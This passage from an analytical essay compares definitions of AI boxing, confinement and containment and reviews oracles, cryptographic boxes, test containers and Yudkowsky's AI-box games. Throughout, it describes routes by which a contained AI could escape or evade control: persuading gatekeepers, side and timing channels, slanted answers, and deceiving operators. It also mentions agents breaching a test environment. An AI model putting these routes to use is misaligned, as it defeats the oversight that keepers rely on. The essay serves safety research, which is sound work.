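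The same three writers note in their 2017 *Guidelines* that boxing, containment and confinement "are assumed to mean the same thing". This causes little confusion within the paper, because Babcock and colleagues specify that their barriers must prevent information leaks, manipulation of people and attacks on other computers. They plan for light, medium and heavy versions of this protection. In the heavy version, the AGI can't send messages complex enough to manipulate anyone.

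The assumption causes more trouble when they bring in other people's arguments. They cite Vinge's claim that confinement is impractical and Yudkowsky's box games as objections to containment. But Vinge used "confinement" to cover built-in rules too, which aren't barriers of their kind, and Yudkowsky's games tested a gatekeeper. Neither is evidence about whether a well-built container would protect the results of a test. They reply that containment is only temporary, but they could also have said that some of the objections are about something other than containment in their sense.

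*Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) uses a wider definition, in which a containment system can "prevent, detect, or otherwise control" interactions between an artificial agent and humans, in either direction. Detection alone would be enough, so a system that only recorded every message could qualify. The paper, which is about testing an AI for consciousness, notes that containment also hinders researchers because they can't interact directly with the mind they want to examine.

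Other definitions make containment depend on what the AI does. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, built their containment problem on a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which would decide whether running program *R* on data *D* harms humans. They argued that no algorithm can compute this function for every program. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any program *T* eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs. We would write a new program that runs *T* without harming anybody and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people only if *T* stops, so checking it for harm would show whether *T* stops.

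Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defines a contained machine more narrowly, as one that doesn't leak classified information, and cites Lampson and Yampolskiy. He argues that deciding whether a machine is contained isn't necessarily impossible, because the standard theorem about undecidable properties of programs does not automatically apply to the traits of machines.

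In both arguments, containment is something to discover about a machine, but Lampson had already said that confinement isn't a property of the program. People who put a program behind a wall don't have to predict what it would do without the wall. The metal shield, for example, blocks radio signals from any program, so nobody has to decide whether the program is harmful. The impossibility proof is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that approves only harmless programs for release, but it doesn't show that a wall would fail.

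### Where Barrett and Baum draw the line

Barrett and Baum (2016) distinguish confinement from containment in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster, and they wanted to place each safety measure on it.

They define both words as restricting an AI's effect on the world so that it does not gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. Confinement includes only measures built into the AI system, while containment also includes measures taken in the rest of the world.

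The metal shield is Barrett and Baum's own example of confinement. They count an AI's hardware as part of the AI system, along with its cameras, screens and robot arms. Somebody outside still has to buy and install the shield, but they don't think this affects the rest of the world enough to matter. Code that stops the AI from moving objects and a design that only allows it to answer questions are also confinement.

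The law against connecting the computer counts only as containment. Barrett and Baum mention measures "taken by the rest of society" but leave most of them out of the model. They do include AI enforcement, in which other AIs hold the dangerous one back, and they list the enhancement of human abilities, for example through brain-computer interfaces, so that people can keep up. If enough people had such implants to stop an AI from becoming dominant, they would have contained it without a wall around it, which nobody on SL4 would have called a jail.

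A human gatekeeper is harder to classify, because the screen she reads is part of the AI system but her refusal to let the AI out is not. A box that depends on her refusal seems to be partly confinement and partly a further kind of containment, though most people would think of it as one arrangement.

Defining the words by world domination also sets a very high threshold for failure. An AI that reached the Internet and emptied a thousand bank accounts would still be contained if it went no further. The hundreds of agents that got past the boundary of OpenAI's test environment in 2026 did not defeat containment in this sense either. This definition may suit a model of global catastrophe, but it would be a poor one for a team that wants to know whether its test environment works.

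The wording also has a smaller flaw. Under a literal reading, a measure is confinement only if the AI does not gain the advantage, so a box that failed was never confinement. Barrett and Baum evidently don't mean this, because one branch of their tree is an AI escaping from its containment. Defining the measure by what it is intended to prevent would fix the wording.

Barrett and Baum distinguish confinement from safety. Some writers have argued that connecting an AI to the world could make it safer in certain circumstances. Barrett and Baum reply that keeping it disconnected would still be confinement, since the word doesn't imply that anyone is better off.

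### Two versions of the box

A version of LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* last edited in September 2020 defines boxing as attempts, experiments or proposals to isolate "a powerful AI" so that it can't interact with the world at large, except for "limited communication with its human liaison". An undated version describes the AI as "an unaligned AI" instead, meaning one whose goals are not what people would want. It omits the exception and adds that the AI should be unable to "cause harm".

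The change from "powerful" to "unaligned" matters most to people who don't yet know whether the AI they have built is aligned. Wales imagined boxing an AI that Yudkowsky had done his best to make Friendly. Under the 2020 definition ("powerful"), this is boxing whether or not Yudkowsky succeeded, but under the undated one ("unaligned"), it is boxing only if he failed. Wales would then have to know whether the AI was Friendly before he could say it was boxed, which is what he would be using the box to find out. "Powerful" avoids this problem but excludes weak systems, including any early seed AI that hasn't yet improved itself.

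The undated version is also hard to apply because it leaves out communication. An AI that can't interact with the world presumably can't talk to anyone. But the same text includes the question of whether you can prevent the AI "from convincing you to let it out", which would be an odd worry if the AI couldn't talk. Conversation is probably an unstated assumption.

An older page, LessWrong's *AI boxing*, defines the box itself as "a confined computer system" where an AGI resides, again with limited communication to a human liaison. A law against connecting a computer could count as boxing, since it can be seen as an attempt or a proposal to isolate the AI on that computer, but it could never be a box because it isn't a computer system. The metal shield could be part of either, except that under the "unaligned" definition it would not count as boxing if the AI inside turned out to be well disposed.

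The older page also lists ways to keep an AGI in its box, from physical isolation to periodic memory resets and "motivational control". Bostrom put motivation in the opposite category from boxing. If boxing is defined to include motivational control, a report that boxing works may mostly mean that the AI didn't want to leave.

In general use, "AI confinement" has become even broader and now means all of capability control. It includes kill switches and monitoring as well as barriers, so an AI with free access to the Internet is "confined" as long as somebody can switch it off. Since boxing is only one method of capability control, an objection to confinement in this sense may have nothing to do with boxes. The metal shield clearly counts as confinement here, but the law may not, because people who use the word this way usually mean technical procedures.

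### Jails and sandboxes in everyday software

Programmers were already using jails before the SL4 thread. Since the late 1970s, Unix systems have had a command called chroot, which makes one folder look to a program like the entire file system. The program can't open files outside that folder by name, but chroot doesn't restrict its use of the network, and doesn't reliably confine a program with an administrator's powers. In 2000, FreeBSD, a free operating system descended from Unix, introduced a stronger mechanism called "jail". An administrator gives each jail its own files, host name and network address. Even a user with full powers inside the jail has very limited powers over the rest of the machine.

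These jails share a computer with other programs and can usually communicate over the network. A company might run a public website in one so that an intruder who takes over the site can do less damage. Wales and Feynman may well have known this sense of the word, but a box that an armed visitor enters is a different kind of jail.

"Sandbox" is the more general word for an environment in which a program runs with restricted access to files, the network or hardware. It describes what the environment is built to restrict, whether or not the restrictions hold. In their 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues found that researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product within the previous two years, but the products were still sandboxes. Barrett and Baum's wording, by contrast, makes success part of the definition.

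Stanford's *jai* belongs to both traditions. Its manual introduces it with the words "Jail an AI agent", calls it a "super-lightweight sandbox", and uses "jail", "sandbox", "container" and "confine" within a few lines. The tool is for people who would otherwise give an agent full control of their account. By default it provides only "casual security", and the manual warns that this is no substitute for a proper container.

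In casual mode, the agent can change anything in the folder where the user starts it. If it changes files elsewhere in the user's home folder, jai saves the changes separately without altering the originals. The rest of the file system is read-only. The agent can still read most of the user's sensitive files, so this mode protects them from destruction but doesn't keep them secret. Lampson used "confinement" for nearly the opposite goal, which was to keep data that a customer willingly hands over from reaching anyone else.

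Strict mode gives the agent an empty home folder and a separate user identity, which makes many private files unreadable. In every mode, the agent cannot stop processes outside the jail. Users can also loosen a jail. The manual describes one such setting as "eliminating any security boundary", though it may still protect against accidental deletion. The result is still a jail in the manual's terms.

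All of this concerns a program's access to one user's computer. The manual's examples include installing and running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which normally needs a network connection to reach the model behind it. An agent can therefore be in a jail while in constant contact with the outside. A metal shield that cut the connection would probably stop the agent from working, but it wouldn't affect whether jai had jailed it. A law against connecting the computer wouldn't affect that either, and it would forbid the ordinary use of the tool.

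Someone who reports that an AI "was in a jail" could thus mean that it had no contact with the world, or only that it couldn't delete the user's photographs. The definitions differ most in what they restrict and in whom the AI may talk to:

| Term | Author | Year | What it restricts | Does it allow communication? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confinement | Lampson | 1973 | Information passing to anyone except the caller | Yes, with the caller |
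| Jail | FreeBSD developers | 2000 | A program's files, processes and network address | Usually, over the network |
| AI confinement | Yampolskiy | 2012 | Any exchange of information with the outside | Only what the keepers authorise |
| AGI container | *The AGI Containment Problem* | 2016 | Actions that would make a test unsafe or unreliable | Yes, as far as testing needs it |
| Confinement | Barrett and Baum | 2016 | The AI's effect on the world, by measures built into the AI system | Yes, an AI that answers questions qualifies |
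| Containment | Barrett and Baum | 2016 | The AI's effect on the world, by any measure | Yes |
| Boxing, containment and confinement | Babcock and colleagues | 2017 | Tampering with tests, manipulation, leaks and attacks | Yes, but very little in the heavy version |
| Boxing a "powerful" AI | LessWrong | 2020 | Interaction with the world at large | Limited, with a human liaison |
| Boxing an "unaligned" AI | LessWrong | Undated | Interaction with the world, and harm | Not mentioned |
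| Contained machine | Fox | 2024 | Leaks of classified information | Yes, if nothing classified leaks |
| AI confinement, in the broad sense | General use | No single date | Anything an AI might do | Depends on the method |
| Jail, in casual mode | Stanford | Undated | Changes to files outside the folders the user has opened | Yes |

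## What the walls keep in and what they let through

Most definitions of confinement let the AI communicate a little, but few of them fix how much. A lamp that lights up for "yes" counts as limited communication, and so does a long conversation with one person, though few people would think them equally safe. The proposals are easier to compare in order of what may cross the boundary:

| What may cross | Example | What people get from it | How the AI could still affect the outside |
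| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | A computer running in a vault, with no screen | Nothing, not even news that the program has finished | Heat, radio signals and other physical side effects |
| A few fixed answers | "Yes" or "no" | Answers to questions that the keepers thought of | People act on a false or slanted answer |
| Free text to a gatekeeper | The box in Yudkowsky's games | Explanations, plans and designs | Persuasion, or advice whose effects the gatekeeper misjudges |
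| Free text to many users | A public chatbot | The same, for anyone who asks | The same, through people whom nobody selected |
| Tools and a network | A programming agent | Finished work | Directly |

In the first four rows, apart from physical side effects, the AI can't change much until somebody outside acts. In the last row, the AI's output is itself an action, so limiting the amount of output gives little protection, because even a short command can delete a folder.

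Going from one gatekeeper to many users creates a separate problem, because a project can choose its gatekeeper carefully but can't choose who uses a public service. If only one user in 10,000 would do something dangerous on the AI's advice, a service with a million users has about 100 such users.

### Twenty answers and half an hour of text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options. Twenty such answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one of 2^20 (1,048,576) messages.

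Small changes to the permitted answers can greatly increase how much information the AI can send. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considered letting the AI answer "undetermined" as well. Twenty answers could then form about 3.5 billion messages, or nearly 32 bits. He also considered probabilities given to three significant figures. Each has at least 900 possible values, so 20 of them carry about 200 bits. Armstrong thought finer answers increase the risk but may partly offset it by reducing the number of follow-up questions the keepers need to ask.

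Ordinary conversation carries far more information. Someone reading at 60 words a minute reads 1,800 words in half an hour, or about 10,800 characters including spaces. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the whole conversation carries roughly 10,000 bits, 500 times as much as the 20 answers. The number of possible messages has more than 3,000 digits.

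These figures hold only if the keepers see nothing but the words. If they also notice how long the AI takes to reply, and can tell eight different delays apart, each delay adds up to three bits, and the 20 answers can carry up to 80 bits in total. The keepers can close this channel by holding every answer until a fixed time. They also have to count a refusal to answer as one of the AI's possible replies.

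Twenty bits amount to about 20 characters of English, hardly enough for the AI to argue for its release. But what each bit means depends on the keepers' question. If they ask whether a new drug is safe and the AI falsely answers "yes", that one bit could kill many people. The receiver only has to believe the answer, whereas in Schroeder de Witt's example of a single damaging bit, the receiver had to share the sender's purpose.

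### Chalmers's simulated world

Limiting an AI's output doesn't stop it from learning about its keepers. Chalmers wanted to restrict what it learns as well. *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on his work, uses "singularity" for what Good called an intelligence explosion. Chalmers hoped this explosion could happen inside a simulation.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on one of his talks, lists four rules. People should create the AI in a simulated world, provide "no red pills", allow no external input, and go slowly. (In *The Matrix*, a red pill lets a character leave the simulated world he lives in.) The AI could do as it liked in the simulation but could not act directly on anything outside it. People would observe it in many environments before giving it access to their own.

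Chalmers's argument of 2010 that a perfect seal is impossible or pointless runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them in some way. At the very least, they must be able to observe it.
2. Observing the simulated world lets information out of it.
3. The people who control the simulation can also give the AI access to the outside.
4. A superintelligence that knows enough about human psychology can work out what would lead them to do so.
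5. A superintelligence with that knowledge will therefore get out if it wants to.

Steps 1 and 2 show only that some information gets out. The conclusion that the AI itself gets out depends on the remaining steps. Chalmers thought that an AI with access to human texts could learn enough about people to behave in ways that would make its observers decide to release it, even without talking to anyone.

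This is why Chalmers cared so much about input. He wanted the keepers to avoid communicating directly with the AI, give it no information about people, and remove any quirks that might reveal that its world was designed. A world where every distance was a power of two, for example, would look like the work of someone with a digital computer. He suspected that even these precautions would fail against a superintelligence, which might plan for the possibility that it had designers. By then he had relaxed his rule from "no external input" to minimising input.

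The first two steps are hard to deny, but they apply whether a channel carries a single bit or a library's worth of information. Keepers who learn only whether a program passed a test receive one bit, which might be very valuable to them. A channel can therefore carry very little and still be useful. Its safety depends on how much information it carries and what the keepers do with it.

Step 3 describes how the keepers organise their work, which they could change. Step 4 would be harder for the AI if the person with the key never dealt with it, as in the improved version of Wales's box.

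Armstrong thought that restricting the AI's knowledge, the obvious way to block step 4, would do little. He ranked it below resetting the AI after each run and below nesting one virtual machine inside another. The AI can learn something from any question. A question about treating heart disease, for example, reveals that its keepers have hearts, that their hearts can fail, and that they want to stay alive. Armstrong added that a superintelligence would be better than people at judging how much could be inferred from a message, so the keepers couldn't know what they had revealed.

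Developers of today's language models can't follow Chalmers's rule about input, because they train the models on an enormous amount of human writing. If such a model became superintelligent and tried to leave, it would already have the knowledge that step 4 requires.

Chalmers thought simulated worlds had better prospects with early systems at or somewhat above the human level, and that it was reasonable to expect at least an initial period when people could observe these systems safely. His argument therefore concerns confining a superintelligence, and it leaves room for testing the systems that come before one.

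Simulating a whole physical world would take a huge amount of computing, and the host computer would limit how far the AI could improve itself. A design that needs less computing would resemble a video game, with simple physics and the characters' minds running separately. Chalmers pointed out that the AIs there would search their bodies, find no brains, and probably conclude that minds aren't physical. They would also find it hard to improve themselves, which rules out a seed AI unless its keepers give it special access to its own code. But that access would be another form of input, since people wrote the code.

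If the keepers didn't like what they saw, they could leave the AIs isolated. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulation full of conscious beings would be "a form of genocide", but that the keepers could slow it down. If the AIs seemed benign, he would first allow limited communication and later give them bodies and access to their own code.

### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The definition doesn't require confinement. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that people often assume oracles are boxed and sometimes treat the two topics as one. They are distinct because "oracle" describes what an AI does and "box" describes where it is. An AI could search the whole Internet and still be an oracle if it only answered questions, and a box could hold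 a robot that does more than answer questions.

Armstrong suggested boxing his oracle in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, filled with inert gas or a vacuum, perhaps with explosives around it and a concrete bunker on top. He preferred "dumb" precautions, since an AI might defeat a very advanced lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". These measures prevent the AI from building things or physically leaving. They don't protect against harm from its answers, and Armstrong did not think boxing alone could make a superintelligence safe.

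Armstrong still thought an oracle was worth pursuing, partly because it would be easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an independent AI to share their values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. He inferred that an oracle needs a much shorter description and is many orders of magnitude easier to make safe.

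The argument is most convincing for factual questions, such as whether a bridge design will carry a given load. But if someone asks how to reduce unemployment, the oracle has to decide which plans to mention and which side effects matter, so the libertarian and the communist would disagree about whether it had answered well.

Armstrong also wanted to check the answers. The keepers would ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time, and after the oracle answered, they would work out a random sample. Suppose the oracle gives 10,000 answers and the keepers check 1,000. If 100 answers are false, they will almost certainly find at least one. If a single answer is false, they have a one-in-ten chance of finding it, and an oracle willing to wait might need only one false answer. The method also can't test answers that are beyond human ability, which are the main reason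 for building a superintelligent oracle.

Another check is to ask several oracles the same question when they can't communicate. A lie would go unnoticed only if they all told the same one. Armstrong thought this unlikely if the oracles were quite different and didn't know one another's motives.

A counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive for lying instead. It chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. For example, its keepers might ask it to forecast next month's rainfall and, on a few randomly chosen occasions, have a machine hide the forecast and score it when the month is over. Only the hidden forecasts count towards the oracle's reward, so it gains nothing by influencing the people who read the others. This assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward, that nobody can interfere with the scoring, and that a machine can eventually check the answer. Few of the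 questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence meet the last condition.

An oracle can also be safe because it is so limited that it has little use. Arbital describes one that would only report whether a mathematical statement has a proof in standard set theory. People might be able to build it safely, but according to Arbital there is no apparent way to use it "to save the world".

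### Christiano's cryptographic box

Even a computer without an output channel gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and Christiano (2010) worried that nobody can be sure what a superintelligence could do with them. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* therefore proposes encrypting the AI while it runs.

The method depends on homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on data without being able to read it. A toy version works for addition. Suppose a customer wants a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and hands over 105 and 207. The stranger returns the sum, 312, and she subtracts 300 to get 12. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much stronger secrets and works for any program. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a scheme that lets a worker without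 the secret key process data in complicated ways without seeing it.

In Gentry's setting the data needs protection from the worker. Christiano used the same tool to protect the world from the program. In his main example, the keepers want a hostile superintelligence to design a friendly AI for them:

1. They encrypt the AI together with all the data it needs, and run it well away from the secret key.
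2. The AI writes the code of a new AI to an output channel, which is also encrypted.
3. The keepers destroy the first AI.
4. An automatic test examines the new code, which is still encrypted. The keepers decrypt only the result, a single bit that tells them whether the code is certifiably friendly.
5. If the code fails, they do nothing. If it passes, they run it in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

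The security argument is a proof by contradiction. Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish one encrypted program from another. If the AI could affect the outside in a way a computer could detect, that effect would distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program and break the encryption. So as long as the encryption holds, the heat and radiation carry no usable message from the AI.

Christiano stated that the encryption relied on a mathematical problem that people believed to be hard but had not proved to be. He also noted that the computer using the key might leak it through radiation, so he suggested doing that part on a quantum computer or, for a formal proof, destroying the key and using a further technique to reveal the final message. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post from December 2023, describes one person's attempt to learn enough mathematics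 and programming to build such a box. "Perfect secrecy" means that no amount of computing power can break the encryption.

The largest assumption is the test in step 4. A superintelligence would look for code that passes the test but isn't friendly, so a test that approved even one dangerous program might be fatal. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to build a hostile superintelligence and verify a mind it had built, yet still be unable to build a friendly AI directly. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but he agreed that the test was the scheme's weak point and that even defining "friendly" formally would be extremely difficult.

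The box can also be used for other purposes. If a mathematical problem has only one correct answer and a computer can check it, the AI can only give the answer or fail to give it. If there are eight correct answers, the AI's choice among them gives it up to three bits of influence. In a follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano imagined a genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter that the owner can set up in any way. The filter can block whatever the owner wants, but it can't by itself make the genie help.

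Computing on encrypted data is also very slow. *FHE can't save us*, a critical post on LessWrong, estimates that it takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as normal. A calculation that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 12 days on the same hardware. At the upper end, this would cancel out the speed advantage of Vinge's prisoner. The post argues that economic incentives discourage anyone from paying for such a box.

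### A room that ends the episode

Christiano's box is meant to hold an AI that is trying to get out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent designed to have no reason to escape.

Their agent works in episodes. During each one, a human operator sits in a sealed room with a computer, exchanges messages with the agent and gives it rewards. The agent tries to get as much reward as it can in the current episode and places no value on later ones. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

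Suppose the agent can either earn eight points by working on its task or persuade the operator to go out and set up a business that would eventually earn it a thousand. The operator can't leave without opening the door, and the episode is over by then, so the thousand points would come too late to count. Money and computers outside the room are worth nothing to the agent for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues therefore presented their design as an exception to the rule that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power.

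Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence will get out if it wants to, but this setup removes the agent's reason to want to. The room still has to be secure, because if the agent could send a signal through the wall and get help before the door opened, it would again have a reason to act on the outside world.

The agent also has to learn the right model of how its actions lead to rewards, and two models might fit its experience equally well. In one, the reward depends on what the operator types during the episode, and in the other, it depends on some later state of the outside world that has so far always matched what the operator typed. An agent that used the second model would have reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues made the agent favour models that need little memory, assuming that a model that also tracks the outside world would need more. They proved that the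 agent eventually becomes unambitious if this and their other assumptions hold. The guarantee doesn't cover the period before then, and developers worry most about a system whose learning is incomplete.

Even a perfectly unambitious agent would have a reason to flatter, frighten or deceive the operator inside the room if that earned it more reward. The operator takes what the agent told him out of the room, and he might do harm by following its advice, even though the agent had no plan for anything that happened after he left.

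### What a test container needs

These designs concentrate on preventing the AI from affecting the outside. Babcock and colleagues also wanted trustworthy test results, and *The AGI Containment Problem* sets out six requirements for a container:

- **No unintended channels.** The AGI must not reach the Internet, communicate by radio interference, read deleted files or store information from one test to the next.
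- **Honest records.** The AGI must not control its log files or what programmers see when they inspect its state.
- **Reliable checks.** Tripwires must be able to shut the AGI down, and it must not be able to remove them or examine them in detail.
- **Reproducibility.** Researchers must get the same result when they run the AGI again on the same inputs, so that they can study odd behaviour.
- **Secure reset.** After a test, researchers must be able to return the hardware to its original state.
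- **Isolation between tests.** Experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware must not be able to communicate.

Stronger barriers don't help meet the requirements for records, checks and reproducibility. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that people could build a suitable container, mostly from existing techniques.

They imagined a test AGI that developers train to get the highest possible score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*, and they did not assume it would be malicious. Human players already use bugs in the game to get otherwise impossible scores. The AGI would have the same reason to use a fault in the software running the game, which it would treat as one more feature of its world.

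Because any one barrier may have an undiscovered flaw, they recommended several layers, with detectors that alert developers when the AGI gets through one. If three layers each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and failed independently, all three would fail only once in 1,000 times. But an AGI that is good at finding flaws would make the failures less independent. The detectors therefore matter as much as the number of layers, because they give developers a chance to shut the AGI down before it gets through the next layer.

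The requirements can also conflict with tight confinement. Christiano's box is excellent at preventing unintended channels, but it is a poor place to study an AI because the keepers can't read the AI's records without decrypting them, and everything they decrypt is output from the AI.

Babcock and colleagues classified containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light containment is about as much of a burden as adopting a software library. Their example is putting the off switch where people can reach it. Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or makes development harder. Fully disconnecting the system from outside networks probably belongs here, since they wrote that this burdens developers significantly. Heavy containment severely reduces the AGI's performance or usefulness, or makes it much harder to develop. Their example is limiting its output to a few multiple-choice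 questions, which they considered effective against an AGI that might persuade people to release it.

"The AGI Containment Problem" (2016) argues that AI research at the time needed only light containment and was unlikely to adopt more, but that this would probably not be enough for an AGI that had shown it could improve itself. It recommends against any two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI past some level of intelligence and, above a still higher level, recommends that researchers handle even its log files with great care. A cautious project would therefore narrow the communication channel as its AI improved, although a more capable AI also has more to offer through a wide channel. Chalmers would instead widen the channel after observation had shown the AI to be benign.

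### Two proposals from 2025

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposed a system for isolating powerful AI models that might cause a catastrophe by accident or malice. The system is a hypervisor, a layer of control between a program and the machine it runs on, and it combines software and hardware barriers with physical means of disconnecting or destroying the machine. It is meant to hold a trained model already in use, so it is a poor match for the jail of the SL4 debate. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that it would make models more expensive to run, and they want laws to require it for dangerous ones. They also call their discussion speculative because the AGI they want to contain did not yet exist.

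*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes using boxes to find out which superintelligences are safe to release. Several very different superintelligences would check one another's claims to be aligned. Humans would stay entirely outside the process, so an AI would have no gatekeeper to persuade. As with Armstrong's separated oracles, the hope is that minds that can't coordinate will agree only on the truth. But they might also agree because they share an interest, and Negozio assumes that they all want to be released.

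The protocol needs superintelligences that differ enough from one another, and Negozio doesn't explain how to create them. It also needs boxes that can hold them, but he lists "No physical boxing blueprint" among its limitations, so somebody else would have to design the boxes first.

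## What counts as getting out

Even a carefully specified box leaves open what it would mean for the AI to get out. Suppose that a drug company runs an AI on a sealed computer and asks it which compounds to test. Any of these events might lead someone to report an escape:

1. A copy of the AI turns up on a rented server in another country.
2. The AI is still running on the company's computer, but it has altered the records of a hospital.
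3. The head of the laboratory decides to connect the AI to the Internet.
4. The AI recommends a compound and the company makes it, with an effect that the AI wanted and the company would have refused.

The first two are breaches, because something crosses the boundary without the keepers' permission. The third is a release. The fourth is neither, because the recommendation goes out through the channel the company built for that purpose.

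| Event | Where the AI runs afterwards | Did the keepers permit the crossing? | What they achieve by switching off their own computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy leaves | Outside, and perhaps inside too | No | Nothing against the copy |
| The AI acts on outside systems from within | Inside | No | They stop it, but any damage remains |
| The keepers release it | Wherever they allow | Yes | It depends on how far they have let it spread |
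| Its permitted answers change the world as it wished | Inside | Yes | They get no more answers, but people may go on acting on the old ones |

Each event calls for a different defence. Armstrong's metal cage and concrete bunker would make the first two harder but do nothing about the others. Giving the key to someone who never talks to the AI helps against an unwise release. To guard against harmful answers, the keepers have to limit what the AI may answer or check what it tells them. One event can also lead to another, as when Vinge's prisoner gives advice that sets it free.

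The first event doesn't require the AI to do anything. A thief who steals the company's backup disks has taken a copy out, whatever the AI's goals are.

The fourth is the hardest to define. An answer counts as an escape only if the AI chose it for its effect and the keepers would have rejected that effect if they had foreseen it. Changing the world isn't enough, because every useful answer does that a little. Suppose the compound cures a disease but leaves the company dependent on the AI for advice about doses. If the company would have accepted that dependence in exchange for a cure, this is ordinary use of the AI. Otherwise, the keepers have lost control of something important, even though their logs contain no unauthorised messages. They would need to know why the AI gave that answer, and they can't learn this from the answer itself.

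### A game about release

The best-known evidence about AI boxes concerns only the third event. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI in a box and another plays its gatekeeper. They talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper may resolve in advance, as firmly as he likes, not to release the AI.

Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 what he wanted the game to settle. People kept telling him that they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to persuade them against their will, and he set out to show that they were wrong. He played the AI in five games:

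| Game | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if Russell refuses | Release |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if McFadzean refuses | Release |
| Third game | Not named in Yudkowsky's account | The gatekeeper pays if he releases the AI | Release |
| Fourth and fifth games | Not named in Yudkowsky's account | The gatekeeper pays if he releases the AI | Two refusals |

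Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the game with McFadzean lasted about four hours. The gatekeeper only has to listen for two hours, but the AI player can continue after that for as long as the gatekeeper is willing.

By Yudkowsky's later account, people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. They seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

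The players in the first two games had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game. He said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games and wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

Under these rules, the AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. He wins only if the gatekeeper sincerely decides to release the AI, so a trick question that gets the gatekeeper to type the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper also doesn't lose if he accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnological device or allows a limited Internet connection, even if a real AI could obviously use either one to escape.

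Yudkowsky therefore excluded the other three events on purpose. He was testing the strong claim that a superhuman mind could take over a human one through a text terminal. A gatekeeper who misjudges a blueprint has made a mistake, but the AI hasn't taken over his mind.

Yudkowsky also narrowed what counts as a release. Only the gatekeeper has the power and the right to let the AI out, and the gatekeeper may not consult friends or a committee. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a real AI under lax security might persuade a night janitor who has a mobile phone to help it, but he excluded this case too. The janitor's help would be a breach, because nobody has given him the right to decide.

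Yudkowsky listed variants that would cover more of these cases. A committee could decide whether to release the AI, or a third party could read the conversation and judge whether the gatekeeper had accepted a gift that would secretly free the AI. He didn't have time to run them himself.

### What three releases in five games can support

The games support the claim that a gatekeeper's resolve can fail. One case is enough to show this, provided the gatekeeper was sincere. The games also give some reason not to rely on being unable to imagine a persuasive argument. McFadzean knew that Russell had let the AI out, said he still couldn't imagine what an AI might say to him, and then let it out himself.

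Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments don't show how often gatekeepers would let the AI out. The five gatekeepers weren't a random sample, and Yudkowsky played the AI each time. Even if they had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Even five games give some evidence that such failures are not extremely rare among people like these players. If each gatekeeper had a one-in-a-hundred chance of giving in, three or more releases would occur in about one of every 100,000 sets of five games.

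The games don't establish that the larger stakes caused the two refusals. The first two gatekeepers gave up a payment of $10 or $20 by releasing the AI, whereas the later ones had to pay much more out of their own pockets. But if the money made no difference and three of the five games ended in release anyway, there would be a 30% chance that the first two were both among those three. The later gatekeepers also held different beliefs about whether an AI could persuade them, and the games can't separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of the money.

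Yudkowsky's results apply only to boxes that let the AI converse with its keeper. A keeper who sees only 20 yes-or-no answers has no such conversation. The rules of his game also assume that the box is otherwise perfect, so however often the keeper releases the AI, the results are not evidence about whether a real AI could get through its software.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people. AI systems changed opinions more than elite debaters did, though coached debaters tied with an AI limited to human speed and message length. The participants weren't guarding anything, and moving someone's opinion by a few points is much easier than getting a gatekeeper to open a box. The limit on speed and length still matters for designing the gatekeeper's channel, because it removed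 the AI's advantage over the debaters but still let the AI converse.

### Secrecy

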